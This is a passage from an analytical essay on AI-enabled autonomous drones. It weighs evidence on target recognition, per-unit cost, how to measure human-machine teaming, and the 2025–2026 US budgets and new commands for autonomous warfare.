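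Neural networks let machines recognise many kinds of object in an ordinary camera picture, rather than only a few kinds of signal, and engineers can add new kinds quickly. This is the clearest technical difference between today's drones and the Harpy, but it is also where evidence of reliability is most lacking. The attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia suggests that an army is willing to let such software pick the final target, but one attack can't show how often the software picks correctly.

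### A price low enough for mass use

In December 2025 the US Army announced that it would spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*), an average of roughly $2,900 each. A Tomahawk costs around $2 million, as much as nearly 700 of these drones. At Ukrainian prices, a terminal guidance module would add only 2 to 3 per cent to the cost of each drone.

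Self-guiding drones are cheaper relative to what they can destroy than any earlier self-guiding weapon. Following a chosen target is an old function, but armies can now put it on weapons they expect to lose by the thousand. The change is recent, since very few of Ukraine's drones had AI features in 2024. Cheap drones therefore came before cheap delegation, which is now becoming more common.

A low price also weakens the incentive to be careful. Planners may spend hours on the target for a $2 million missile because they don't want to waste it. A crew with 50 cheap drones loses little by sending one at something it can't clearly identify, even though the strike may injure or kill people nearby.

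Price has the strongest evidence of the three candidates, and reversibility has the weakest. Recognition could matter more than either, because without it a cheap drone still needs a person to find its target.

### Judging the crew and the machine together

The Board wrote that Sheridan's levels describe how person and machine are interacting at a given moment, and are "not suitable to describe specific milestones". That criticism is compatible with the Board's own claim about delegation if the milestone is the operator gaining a choice over single functions, rather than the vehicle reaching a certain level.

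The Defense Science Board wanted planners to start with the intended result, then work out which combination of human and machine abilities would achieve it. It insisted that an autonomous capability has value only in the context of its mission, surroundings, users and vehicle.

Suppose there are ten enemy vehicles on each of three roads, and a crew has an hour:

| Arrangement | People | Roads searched | Vehicles found | Found per person |
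|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew does everything by hand | 2 | 1 | 6 of 10 | 3 |
| Software navigates, crew searches | 2 | 1 | 8 of 10 | 4 |
| Software navigates and labels vehicles on three drones | 1 | 3 | 15 of 30 | 15 |

The last arrangement is the most advanced on a scale of levels, and it finds the most vehicles per person. But a commander about to send ambulances down one of the roads would prefer the middle arrangement, which misses two vehicles there instead of five. If the labelling software also flags 30 harmless objects, and an analyst needs two minutes to rule out each, the table leaves out an hour of work. Counting the analyst, the last arrangement finds 7.5 vehicles per person.

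Judging progress this way is fairer than counting functions, but it takes a lot of work, because people have to agree on which result to measure and test trained crews in realistic conditions. The Ukrainian hit rates for terminal guidance come fairly close to such a measure, since they count what pilot and software hit together, but they don't include the number of people each hit required. By the Board's test, the ability to delegate counts as progress only when figures like these improve.

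### What budgets and commands reveal

Budgets and new headquarters are a second kind of evidence, because armed forces don't reorganise for every new technology. In late 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) with about $225 million. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* describes it as a "pathfinder" for bringing AI and unmanned systems into the forces. For 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion for it, about 240 times as much. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s Bet on Autonomous Warfare* notes that this is more than the $52.8 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps. Defense One (2026) quotes David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, calling the DAWG request the "largest single commitment to autonomous warfare in history".

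The new funding was still only a request. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) pointed out that nearly all of it depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In September, the group's director said he didn't know whether the money would come, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). In October, Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, as a one-time investment. By November 23, Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" to pass such a bill, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026).

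The Senate Appropriations Committee also questioned the method in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which lists drones among several priorities that need steady funding and states, "None will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone."

Not all of the money would go to delegation, either. Oliverio breaks down a 2027 request of $53.6 billion for a related effort called Drone Dominance, though it is unclear how much this overlaps with the other sums. The request includes $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defending against them and $13.5 billion for logistics. Only $4.5 billion, about a twelfth, is for "collaborative autonomy". The share spent on autonomy is probably higher, because some of the drones will come with autonomy software, but an army could spend most of this budget while its operators still steered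 every drone by hand.

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to have a four-star commander and powers resembling those of a separate service. Vincent reports that a team called Project Agincourt will spend a year preparing the command, and that the armed services will introduce career paths for robotics specialists (*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The career paths are better evidence of a lasting change than the command itself, because they suggest that the services expect to need these specialists for decades.

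In early December the Command was still a plan. An internal memo of November 30, obtained by Vincent, set deadlines of January 7 for nominating the commander and October 1, 2027, for reaching "initial operational capability". A new combatant command needs legislation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reported that a Senate committee had proposed a provision in June that would allow one. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that the start-up money was to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill.

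All this shows that American leaders believe in a turning point and want to be seen acting on it, but it is much weaker evidence of what their robots can do. DAWG's predecessor, Replicator, was meant to acquire thousands of cheap drones quickly. According to Defense One, the chosen drones had persistent technical problems and were hard to connect to existing command systems. By contrast, CSIS treats Ukraine's Delta, which volunteers started, as a model for the much richer American forces.

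Organisations can also change faster than equipment. Ilachinski cites a 2009 finding that Pentagon programmes took 91 months on average to go from comparing options to a first working capability. The Command has given itself one year, and it could meet that deadline with a commander, a staff and a budget even if each of its drones still needs its own pilot.
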